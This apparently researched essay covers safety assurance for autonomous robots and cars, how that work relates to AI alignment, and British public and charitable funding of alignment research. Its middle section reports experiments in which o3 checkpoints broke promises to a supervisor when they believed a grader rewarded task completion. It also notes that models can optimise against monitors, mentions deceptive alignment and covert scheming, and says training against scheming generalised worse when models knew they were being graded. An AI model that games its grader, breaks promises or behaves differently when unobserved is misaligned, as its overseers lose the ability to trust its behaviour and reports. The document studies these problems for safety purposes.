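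They checked these programs by model checking, which explores every state a program can reach instead of a sample. For the delivery robot, the engineers would list every input the decision-making code can receive, such as "person ahead", "order late" and "battery low". The model checker tries the inputs in every combination and order, and in each resulting state it checks a property the engineers have chosen, for instance that the robot never drives forward unless it believes the path is clear.

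Suppose one rule makes the robot wait while someone is in front of it, and another cancels any waiting when an order is late. If an order becomes late while a person is still there, the second rule starts the motors. The model checker will reach this combination, even though a tester might never produce it.

Dennis and colleagues found gaps of this kind in satellite software they had already tested in simulation and on physical models. For example, the program had no adequate plan for a report of a broken thruster after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The model checker took ten seconds to explore 33 states when no faults were possible, but nearly 80 minutes to explore 16,609 states when any of three thrusters could break. The team had to restrict the inputs for most experiments.

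The proof covers only what the agent does given its beliefs, a limit the group acknowledged. In another example, they proved that a car's cruise control accelerates only when it believes the car is a safe distance from the one ahead. If the sensor readings are wrong, the car can obey the rule and still crash. Separate evidence about the sensors can address this problem, but the delivery robot's belief "path clear" comes from a neural network, whose reliability is much harder to establish.

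Engineers still use the approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes the same type of agent for robots in dangerous places, partly because engineers can check the exact code the robot will run. They do this before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

### Testing the learned parts

A neural network contains no list of rules for a model checker to explore. Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, cite a proof that a small network used to avoid collisions between drones gives consistent alerts. Proofs about images are less useful. They typically show that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, which is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

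So engineers rely mainly on testing. Under the York method they keep three sets of data: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which the developers never see because they might otherwise tune the network to it. The data must also match the people the system will be used on and the places it will be used. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, so its impressive overall accuracy was weak evidence of how well it worked for women. An AI ethics researcher would make the same complaint and want the same test.

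A robot that passes thousands of people can reduce the effect of a network's 0.93 accuracy by combining pictures, since its camera takes many each second. Suppose the network misses a person in 7% of frames and the robot goes by the majority of five frames. If the misses were independent, the robot would overlook about 0.3% of people. The misses usually aren't independent, because someone half hidden by a van is half hidden in all five frames. Even 0.3% is about 3,000 times worse than one in a million, so the designers add the laser scanner and then test the whole robot.

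### How many trials it takes

Suppose the council will license the robot if its maker can show, with 95% confidence, that it strikes a pedestrian in fewer than one in a million encounters. If encounters are independent and each has probability p of a strike, the chance of n encounters without a strike is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

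(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to use it. For a bound of one in a million, n must be about three million.

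A hundred robots with 50 encounters a day each would need 600 days to reach 3 million encounters. A single strike would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million. The council might want a stricter limit than one strike in a million encounters, because 1,000 robots would have 50,000 encounters a day and, at that rate, would hit somebody every 20 days on average.

The 95% means that a robot worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot is safe enough.

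Cars need far more testing because fatal accidents are rare per mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), whose funders included EPSRC and Intel, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the standard calculation, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe.

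They developed a method that also counts evidence from before the road tests, such as proofs about a simple emergency-stop system. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles of road testing. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the standard calculation requires. A good test record is therefore much stronger evidence of safety for a system that engineers already had reason to trust.

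### When the software or the surroundings change

The 3/n rule assumes the robot and its conditions stay the same. Suppose after 300 days and 1.5 million clean encounters, the maker retrains the network to recognise electric scooters. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, because those encounters tested a network that is no longer in use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that every software version of a driverless car needs some road testing of its own.

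Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from one software version to the next. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles and then receives an update. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the car needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement, because the earlier evidence was about the old version. A company that updates its software every month could never gather enough evidence from driving alone. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning in use, which Nick Jennings had discussed with MPs in 2016.

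New surroundings can do as much damage as new software. Suppose the robot strikes 0.1 people per million encounters in ordinary light, but 20 per million when a low sun shines into its cameras. In the summer trials, only 1% of encounters happen in low sun, so the average is about 0.3 strikes per million, and the robot has roughly a 41% chance of completing three million encounters without a strike. In winter, 40% of encounters happen in low sun and the average rises to about 8 per million, eight times the limit. The engineers didn't know that the angle of the sun mattered. The robot never left its permitted conditions, since low sun is still daylight, and nobody cheated in the tests.

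The trials also have to be independent. Three million encounters with the same few thousand commuters on the same streets provide much less information than the same number with strangers across the town.

### Monitoring at run time

Since engineers can't foresee every condition, they also design the machine to monitor its operating conditions as it works. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Other monitors detect inputs unlike the training data, or outputs that make no physical sense. If a pedestrian disappears from the network's output for a few frames, for example, the car should act as if the person is still there, since people don't vanish.

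*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the main system proposes an action, a separate checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. A fallback that only has to stop the robot safely can be much simpler than the main system, so engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposed building model checking into the agent, so that it could examine the likely consequences of its choices while operating.

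The checker can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the robot's log records only that the checker was wrong four times in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell whether it missed four pedestrians or braked for four shadows. Salako and Muhammad showed that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log leaves some doubt, because once the robot has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have hit the person. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened, relying partly on a model of how people move.

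### The safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries later adopted it. One common format divides the case into claims, arguments and evidence. Part of the delivery robot's might look like this:

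| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never drives forward unless it believes the path is clear | The decision-making code obeys this rule in every state it can reach | Model-checking results |
| The belief "path clear" is almost always right | The cameras and the laser scanner rarely miss the same person | Tests on unseen data in each kind of light |
| The robot stops when conditions are outside its limits | Its monitors detect darkness, glare and heavy rain | Trials in those conditions |
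| It strikes fewer than one pedestrian per million encounters | A worse robot would very probably have struck someone by now | Three million clean encounters with the current software |

The middle column explains why the evidence supports the claim, so that a critic can challenge the reasoning by asking, for instance, whether the cameras and the scanner would both miss a child crouching behind a bin.

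Hawkins and colleagues provide reusable patterns for such arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses their method to build a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. The method produces 34 separate items of evidence, so making the case for even one component takes a lot of work. Habli, one of the York researchers, has extended the approach beyond physical safety by working with the Turing Institute on an open-source tool for arguing that a system respects ethical principles (The Alan Turing Institute, *Defining AI safety*, 2024).

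A company can write a safety case at the end of a project to justify what it has already decided to sell, a weakness engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

### Where alignment differs

Everyone knows what it means for a robot to hit someone. But a general-purpose AI agent that ran the whole delivery business and had to keep customers happy could cheat, for instance by making complaints hard to submit, much as the hospital agent could cheat on its waiting times. The company can ban that, but nobody could list everything else the company wouldn't want the agent to do.

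The York method already deals with a milder form of this problem. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the requirements they write down. They think it has become significant because machines are taking over judgements that people used to make. In their standard argument for a machine-learning component, they assume that its safety requirements are correct and leave the safety case for the whole system to justify this. That is reasonable for a pedestrian detector, but for the agent running the business, getting the requirements right is a large part of the problem.

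A system may fail to learn even a good requirement. Developers often train a model by having an automated grader score its work. The model may learn to do what the developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one act the same way, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

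Researchers from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

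A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's influence had grown during training.

The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 sets of coding tests. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training, which makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to anything they read. In an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat for reward.

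These results don't show how a finished product would behave, because the o3 versions had no safety training. As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version well below its original level, probably because so much material about honesty made the model more honest in general. But the late version's 78-point gap is too large to dismiss.

Suppose testers ran that late version through three million trials in which it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and it kept every promise. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one broken promise per million trials, but only for situations in which the model held that belief. The robot's trouble with low sun is similar, but engineers can measure glare and have no comparable instrument for what a model believes about its grader.

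A run-time monitor may not solve the problem, because a model can optimise its behaviour to pass the monitor, as it can with any other grader. Model checking is also hard to transfer to language models, because nobody writes their beliefs into code. Dennis and colleagues could prove things about their agents' beliefs because programmers had written those beliefs explicitly.

### Where the two fields overlap

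Alignment researchers would like a readable account of a system's beliefs and goals, close to what Fisher's group had. Interpretability researchers try to recover one from a neural network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's reasoning about its grader sometimes appears in that activity but not in what the model writes. An assurance engineer could use interpretability tools to check whether a pedestrian detector responds to people or to the crossing they are standing on.

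The fields also share the problem of specification. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system can pass its acceptance tests on a single measure and still behave in ways nobody intended, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the alignment paper that MPs mentioned in 2016. Both fields also face the problem of robustness. The robot dazzled by low sun and the model facing an unfamiliar grader are both in conditions that their tests didn't cover.

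Safety assurance and alignment overlap most visibly in safety cases for advanced models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

Feakins and colleagues, who work at a UKRI-funded doctoral centre in York, think alignment researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They object that developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They outline a safety case in which the developer has to show how it controlled each danger during training, at release and afterwards. One of their two examples is deceptive alignment, where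 a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different aim. They think alignment researchers should use safety assurance as the foundation for their work.

Others doubt that traditional safety cases are an adequate foundation for assuring advanced AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that these cases depend on a system behaving as specified and on analysts having examined all the hazards. Advanced models undermine both conditions because their abilities and risks emerge from the data and scale of their training. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal proof to be difficult for general-purpose networks. They also report that the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning habits and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to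 collect evidence about risk throughout development.

One of their own examples of risk reduction shows the limits of that reply. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the wrong goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, the same work found that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A safety case would help a reviewer see that the argument depends on the model behaving just as well when it doesn't expect to be graded. But it wouldn't provide evidence that the model behaves that way, and Højmark and colleagues have so far offered a way to measure the problem but not to fix it.

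## Who paid for alignment research in British universities before 2023

British public funders paid for some alignment research before 2023, mainly by supporting PhD students who chose their own topics. The sums were probably small. Charities and foreign donors more often set out to fund work on very capable AI.

Public funding for this research is hard to measure. UKRI lists its awards in an online database, Gateway to Research, but nobody seems to have published a count of the alignment awards in it, and its records of PhD projects are patchy. Particular students, fellows and grants are better evidence.

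### Doctoral centres

In February 2019 UKRI announced £100 million for 16 AI doctoral centres, which provided the extra PhD places Hall and Pesenti had asked for. King's College London and Imperial College London won a centre in Safe and Trusted AI. An even split would have given each centre about £6.25 million and 62 students, though UKRI may not have divided the money evenly.

King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) defined a system as safe if someone can give some assurance about how it will behave, and trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme uses this vocabulary, which doesn't settle whether a system has learned the right goals.

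The centre concentrated on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down a system's knowledge and rules in an explicit language. *PhD programme*, from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, gives the reasons: engineers can verify explicit models, and people can understand the explanations they produce. Michael Fisher's group at Liverpool had chosen readable "rational agents" for similar reasons. But the systems that worried ministers in 2023 were large neural networks without explicit models, so the centre's methods were less relevant to them than its name suggests.

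Some of its students worked on alignment anyway. Francis Rhys Ward used game theory and reward learning, which is working out from people's behaviour or judgements what an AI system should be rewarded for, to study situations in which people and artificial agents interact. In his profile for the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, he praised his supervisors for letting him pursue his own technical interests.

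Alex Jackson, another student there, considered teaching a machine a person's moral views through conversation, according to *Alex Jackson* by the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI. The machine would look for contradictions in what the person said and help resolve them. Suppose a nurse says the sickest patient should always come first, but later puts a child ahead of a sicker adult. The machine could ask whether children are an exception or she has changed her mind. It would then use the resulting "moral model" to act in situations they had not discussed.

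This could help with writing better requirements for general-purpose agents, but people would still need to be able to put their values into words.

*Training the next generation of experts*, a news page from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, reports that Jazon Szabo, from the centre's first intake, contributed to a 2022 paper on combining quantitative and qualitative reasoning for value alignment. It also reports papers by other students on ethical arguments and on whether supposedly fair classification systems are fair in their effects. The centre later reported a student paper on safe and efficient motion planning for robots. Because the centre covered ethics and assurance as well as alignment, its whole grant belongs in the broad total for AI risk funding, but only the alignment students' share could count towards the narrow one.

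EPSRC already funded a doctoral centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems at Oxford. Its founding director, Stephen Roberts, predicted that machines able to "learn, adapt and act independently of human control" would revolutionise society (Somerville College's *Somerville professor wins government funding for new Oxford doctoral training centre*). He described this as an opportunity for Britain in sectors such as energy and transport.

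The AIMS CDT taught machine learning, robotics, sensor systems and verification, and its *Annual Review 2023* (2023) describes industrial partnerships as central to its work. By then its director was Michael Osborne, who had told MPs in 2016 that his field treated interpretability as secondary. Students chose their research projects at the end of their first year, so EPSRC had committed the money before anyone knew what most of them would study.

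### Turing AI Fellowships

The £46 million for Turing AI Fellowships funded several schemes for established researchers, who had more time and money than a PhD student. The Turing Institute chose five fellows in 2019. UKRI then appointed 15 Acceleration Fellows with £20 million, plus £2.3 million from a mathematics programme because some applications were so mathematical (UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research*). Another five senior academics shared £18 million from the government and £15.7 million from industry, according to Research Professional News' *Fellowships aim to have "transformative effect" on international AI research*.

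Yarin Gal's fellowship at Oxford was the most plainly about safety. He worked on Bayesian deep learning, which aims to measure how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. An ordinary network may classify a picture with high confidence even when it is unlike any in its training data. A Bayesian method compares predictions from many plausible versions of the network, and if they differ, the system can pass the decision to a person.

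Gal proposed public challenges based on real industrial problems, so that competing researchers would produce tools for using deep learning safely (University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*). The fellowship therefore counts toward the broad total. Better estimates of uncertainty might also help with alignment, for example by showing when a system is unsure what people want, but they would help less with a system that is confident in the wrong goal.

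Two of the senior fellows also worked on robustness. According to the University of Oxford, Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge received £2.6 million from UKRI for *Advancing Modern Data-Driven Robust AI*. Philip Torr at Oxford set out to make deep neural networks more robust. Both awards probably belong in the broad total, though it is hard to separate work on robustness for safety from work on robustness to improve products. A related Cambridge grant, UKRI's *Machine Learning for Tomorrow*, probably belongs in neither total, because it presents robustness, alongside efficiency, flexibility and automation, mainly as a way to make machine learning useful in more applications.

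UKRI funded a fellowship at King's College London that addressed AI risk but not alignment. The abstract of *Turing AI Fellowship* begins with an estimate that AI could add £232 billion to the economy by 2030. It mentions the "super-human ability for decision-making" of new AI systems and warns of "huge risks", but attributes those risks to uncertified systems, biased data and a lack of transparency. It presents greater trust as the way to spread AI through the economy.

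Most fellowships had aims other than alignment research. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists projects on healthcare and high-value manufacturing. EPSRC's head, Lynn Gladden, said the Acceleration Fellowships would advance careers and produce AI technologies "with societal impact". These aims allowed fellows to study alignment but did not encourage it.

### Charities and foreign donors

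In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute received almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams around the world to fund, with extra money from Open Philanthropy, an American funder (Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*). The institute planned to award about $7 million, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

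Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who won one of the grants, said the programme filled a gap in international research funding. Her grant gave her a reason to favour the programme, but as president of the main international conference on AI, she also knew what other funders offered.

The largest award, about £1 million, was shared by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Oxford said it would make the Oxford institute the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of AI smarter than people (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Ghahramani's fellowship was worth more than twice as much as this award, so a public funder could have become one of the field's main supporters in 2015 for the cost of a single senior fellowship.

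Some of that £1 million was for non-technical research. The proposal, quoted in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), included studying the strategic implications of AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas, and how policymakers should respond. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave evidence to MPs the following year, also had a grant from the programme to model whether safety researchers should prepare for AI systems that are far off or work on nearer-term problems (Future of Life Institute).

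A small, more technical project at Cambridge concerned an AI system that improves itself and is meant to make only safe changes. Such a system could require a mathematical proof that its successor will act safely. But the successor will also act on proofs, so the system has to rely on the successor's reasoning. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough to express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent one could "prove" that any action is safe. The researchers planned to build toy versions of agents that use partial solutions to this problem. Robotics programmes were unlikely to fund this work in 2015, because robots were not close to designing their own successors.

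The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, made a much larger grant of £10 million in December 2015. It created the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a partnership between Cambridge, Oxford and other universities (Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*). One of the centre's projects was on alignment. The Future of Humanity Institute and a centre at Berkeley led it and looked for ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value alignment problem*).

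Charities sometimes funded AI ethics rather than research on long-term risks. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, gave the Leverhulme Centre's Cambridge team €2 million (about £1.9 million) to study how AI might threaten human values, including through misinformation and racial bias in healthcare. The team also planned to develop design principles against discrimination (IET's *AI undermining core human values becomes target of £1.9m grant*). UKRI could easily have funded this work.

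The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk through *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* and a later project on global risks, which covered AI along with pandemics and biodiversity loss (Templeton World Charity Foundation). Teesside University, which had no centre specialising in existential risk, ran a project on the existential risks of AI during 2021. The project was named after a fund at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity (Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*).

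### Learning what people want from what they do

For example, charities paid for two Oxford projects on a problem in reward learning, which is that people don't always do what is best by their own standards.

The Future of Life Institute recommended $227,212 for Owain Evans to study how to infer human values (Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*). If someone who is trying to eat less sugar walks past a bakery and buys a doughnut, a system that assumes people always choose what they want will conclude that this person wants more doughnuts. Evans and his colleagues built a model that allowed for false beliefs and for preferences that change as temptation gets closer. They then described people's choices to volunteers, who also explained them by false beliefs and changing preferences, without prompting. Overall, the volunteers and the model inferred similar preferences (Future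 of Life Institute).

Joar Skalse, a doctoral student in computer science, later asked how badly a system's conclusions can go wrong when it has the wrong model of people. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for his doctorate (AIhub's *Joar Skalse*). He and his supervisor, Alessandro Abate, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) names the three assumptions that most of these methods make:

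- Under optimality, people always take one of the best available actions.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, people take better actions more often, and the odds depend on how much better they are.
- Under causal entropy maximisation, people balance reward against keeping their behaviour random, and allow for their own future randomness when they choose.

Suppose a system is watching a nurse who often has to choose between a very sick patient and one who has waited longer. She sees the sicker patient first 80% of the time. If the system assumes she always makes the choice she thinks is best, it must conclude that she thinks the two choices are equally good, since she sometimes makes each.

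Boltzmann rationality gives a more sensible answer. For two choices, the formula is:

odds of the better choice = exp(β × difference in value)

Here β measures how consistent the nurse is. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so with β set to 1 the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. If her true β is 2, the real difference is only about 0.69. The system then overestimates the difference but still correctly identifies which patient she thinks should come first. The size of the difference matters when the system compares one very sick patient with three who have waited for hours.

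Suppose the patients who have waited longest tend to shout, and the nurse sees them first 60% of the time even though she believes sicker patients should come first. The system will infer her priorities backwards, and another year of data will only make it more confident in that mistake.

Skalse and Abate proved, for each of the three assumptions, exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from it before the system draws false conclusions about the reward. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will rank the nurse's two patients correctly if, more than half the time, she makes the choice she thinks is better.

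Developers can use such conditions to judge whether a method will work despite a known human weakness, but they need psychologists to identify the weaknesses. A trained system may also not pursue even a correctly inferred reward, as later experiments on reward-seeking showed. The research still fits the narrow definition well, because a mistaken reward becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable.

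Public funding followed soon after, when Charlie Griffin began a doctorate at Oxford in September 2023 with an EPSRC studentship. Griffin planned to build on the reward theory that Abate's group had developed and study how people should design rewards if AI systems become very good at earning them. One idea was to have a system optimise an imperfect reward only "softly", so that it avoids the extreme strategies in which earning the reward does most damage. Another was to have the system treat its goal as uncertain and ask people questions (UKRI's *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

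This is alignment research, and it began five months after ministers announced the taskforce. But EPSRC paid for it from a general training grant that had started in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. When EPSRC awarded the grant, it did not know that any of the money would go to alignment.

### What a grant count could show

A keyword search of Gateway to Research that covered only the main grants would miss work like Griffin's, because the subject appears in the student's own record. Student records can also omit the subject. In UKRI's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines & Systems*, the abstract for one Oxford student states only that the student will choose a project at the end of the first year. A keyword search won't find the research in such cases unless someone updates the record.

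Searches would also return a lot of irrelevant work, because geneticists align sequences, physicists align lasers, and "safety" could refer to a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone would have to read each abstract, and whether borderline cases counted would depend on how that person defined alignment.

Universities also contributed their own money, which UKRI's database may not show. Oxford gave each of its two senior Turing fellows £300,000 from a central fund and £100,000 from their division (University of Oxford).

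There also seems to be no published estimate of the government's share of AI safety funding in these years. The charitable grants with known amounts total about £13 million, most of it from the Leverhulme Trust. Charities gave at least this much to British research on AI's risks and wider effects, since the total excludes the Templeton grants and others, but only part of the £13 million went to alignment research.

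The 2019 doctoral centres cost about £100,000 per student, so public funding for Ward, Jackson and Szabo would come to roughly £300,000. If there were ten times as many students like them, the total would be £3 million, less than a tenth of the £33 million for trustworthy autonomous systems. Public spending on alignment before 2023 could have been well above £3 million if many lecturers or fellows worked on it under other headings. By the time of their first 60 grants, the AI Security Institute and its partners had put together £27 million for alignment research.

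Gateway to Research lists only the projects UKRI funded, so even a complete count of alignment awards would not explain why there were so few. It would leave out the proposals that panels rejected and the researchers who never applied.

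## From strategy papers to the AI Safety Institute, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021 the British government said in a published strategy that it took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously. When it announced the £100 million taskforce 19 months later, it at first gave mostly other reasons.

### The advice of early 2021

The AI Council, the advisory body that came out of the Sector Deal, proposed a national AI strategy in its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021. In most of the roadmap's 16 recommendations, the council asked ministers to "double down" on things they already paid for, such as PhD places, fellowships and the Turing Institute. Adrian Smith, who ran the institute, sat on the council.

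The council came closest to asking for safety research when it suggested "moonshots", meaning large, risky programmes that each pursue one ambitious goal. One example was a programme to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". Its stated reason was that such methods would speed up the use of AI across many sectors.

The council also told the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. That period includes the dates by which AI had an even chance of reaching human level, according to the surveys Owen Cotton-Barratt had described to MPs. The council did not mention AGI, alignment or existential risk, but it did warn that people who knew nothing about AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear".

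The council must have known about the subject. It thanked more than 100 outside experts, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had written a book about the problem of controlling advanced AI.

The council also recognised that recent advances in AI came from increases in training data, network size and computing power by "factors of a million or more". Yet it wanted the Turing Institute to "leap-frog" this kind of machine learning, for example by finding ways to learn from small datasets. It did not ask what would happen if companies kept making their models bigger, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-3.

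No funder seems to have launched the moonshot on safe AI, though ministers did write the strategy.

A month later, UKRI published its own review of AI, *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), in which it valued its current AI portfolio at more than £1 billion. About £530 million of this was for people and skills, £410 million for strategic investments that used or supported AI, and £135 million for research and innovation. The £33 million for trustworthy autonomous systems was equivalent to about 3% of the total.

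UKRI said it would support "responsible and trustworthy" AI, and it wanted researchers to consider where people would use the technology and what the public thought of it when designing it. The autonomous systems programme already took this approach, and UKRI's later award to Responsible AI UK continued it.

### A request with prices attached

That June, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). *Future Proof* made more specific proposals for the government's coming AI strategy and spending review, with help from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

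They rated the government's attention to AI risk as "amber", meaning that it had some policies but not many. They praised the official guidance on AI ethics and the Turing AI Fellowships. But they thought policymakers talked a lot about bias, transparency and accountability while spending very little on the full range of risks that worried safety researchers. Their main requests on AI were:

| Request | Estimated cost per year |
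|---|---|
| Free computing power for socially beneficial AI and for research on safety, security and alignment | £35 million |
| A safety authority for defence software, including AI | £5 million |
| A scheme to bring AI experts into government | £1.5 million |
| Monitoring of progress in AI | £600,000 |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems throughout their use | £200,000 |
| Technical research on AI safety | no figure |

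The computing power came first because academics could no longer afford to experiment on the largest models. Ord and colleagues argued that this had pushed research towards short-term aims.

They divided the technical research into four areas: alignment, robustness, interpretability and the assurance of deep learning systems. They noted that traditional assurance methods usually don't work on these systems.

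They suggested three bodies that could pay for this research: the Turing Institute, the autonomous systems hub at Southampton, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new £800 million agency for ambitious research. So they were not asking ministers to create anything new. However, they gave no figure for the research itself, which made it easier for officials to agree with the idea without budgeting for it.

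Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on research funding, and Tildy Stokes, a consultant to the think tank, made the case to a wider audience in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer* (2021). They cited Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, and explicitly asked for public money for alignment and interpretability.

In the March 2023 Budget, ministers promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and a national AI Research Resource, far more than the think tank had asked for. The money was for AI research in general, with no free computing allowance for people working on safety.

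### The National AI Strategy

The UK government published its ten-year *National AI Strategy* in September 2021. It was mainly a plan for growth, but in a section on risk, safety and long-term development, ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field.

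This was a clear change from 2018, when the House of Lords committee on AI had set superintelligence aside and ministers had not raised it in their reply. But they also wrote that their "first focus" was on the effects of existing systems.

The commitments that followed were mostly to assess and monitor. The Office for AI would coordinate work on long-term risks across government, including checking how much technical expertise departments had and whether research infrastructure was worth funding. The government would follow progress in AI more closely and treat both narrow and general AI as a top-level security issue. Officials could do most of this within existing budgets.

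Only one commitment dealt directly with research. It was a planned national programme of AI research and innovation, which ministers expected to support safety through its "emphasis on AI theory". The programme belongs in neither total for AI risk funding because safety was only a by-product, although theory can help with safety, as in Skalse and Abate's proofs about reward learning.

People who had wanted such a statement noticed it immediately. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about long-term risks, picked out the passage on AGI (*UK's new 10 year National AI Strategy released today*). Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Ord said in a joint statement that the government was "taking a leadership position" by accepting its responsibility to anticipate such risks. Supporters of *Future Proof* gave the report some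 of the credit. This is plausible because Ord and his co-authors had written it with the strategy in mind.

The first funding after the strategy came at the Conservative Party conference that October, when Rishi Sunak, then the chancellor, announced more awards for leading AI researchers and 2,000 scholarships for disadvantaged students to take a master's degree in AI. The University of Birmingham expected the next announcements in the Budget and spending review, and thought the most anticipated was a set of regional and national research networks linked to the Turing Institute. None of this was for alignment, although a researcher with one of the awards could have chosen to work on it.

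### The white paper of March 2023

Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the government published its next major statement, a white paper on regulation. Ministers proposed that existing regulators apply common principles, including safety, to AI in their own sectors, without a new law. They cited existential risk from AGI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk that a central government team should monitor.

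The money announced with the white paper was £2 million for a "sandbox", where companies could try out new products with help from regulators. By November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set up the central team, called the Central AI Risk Function. But ministers had also announced plans for a taskforce on foundation models in the same month as the white paper.

### The taskforce changes direction

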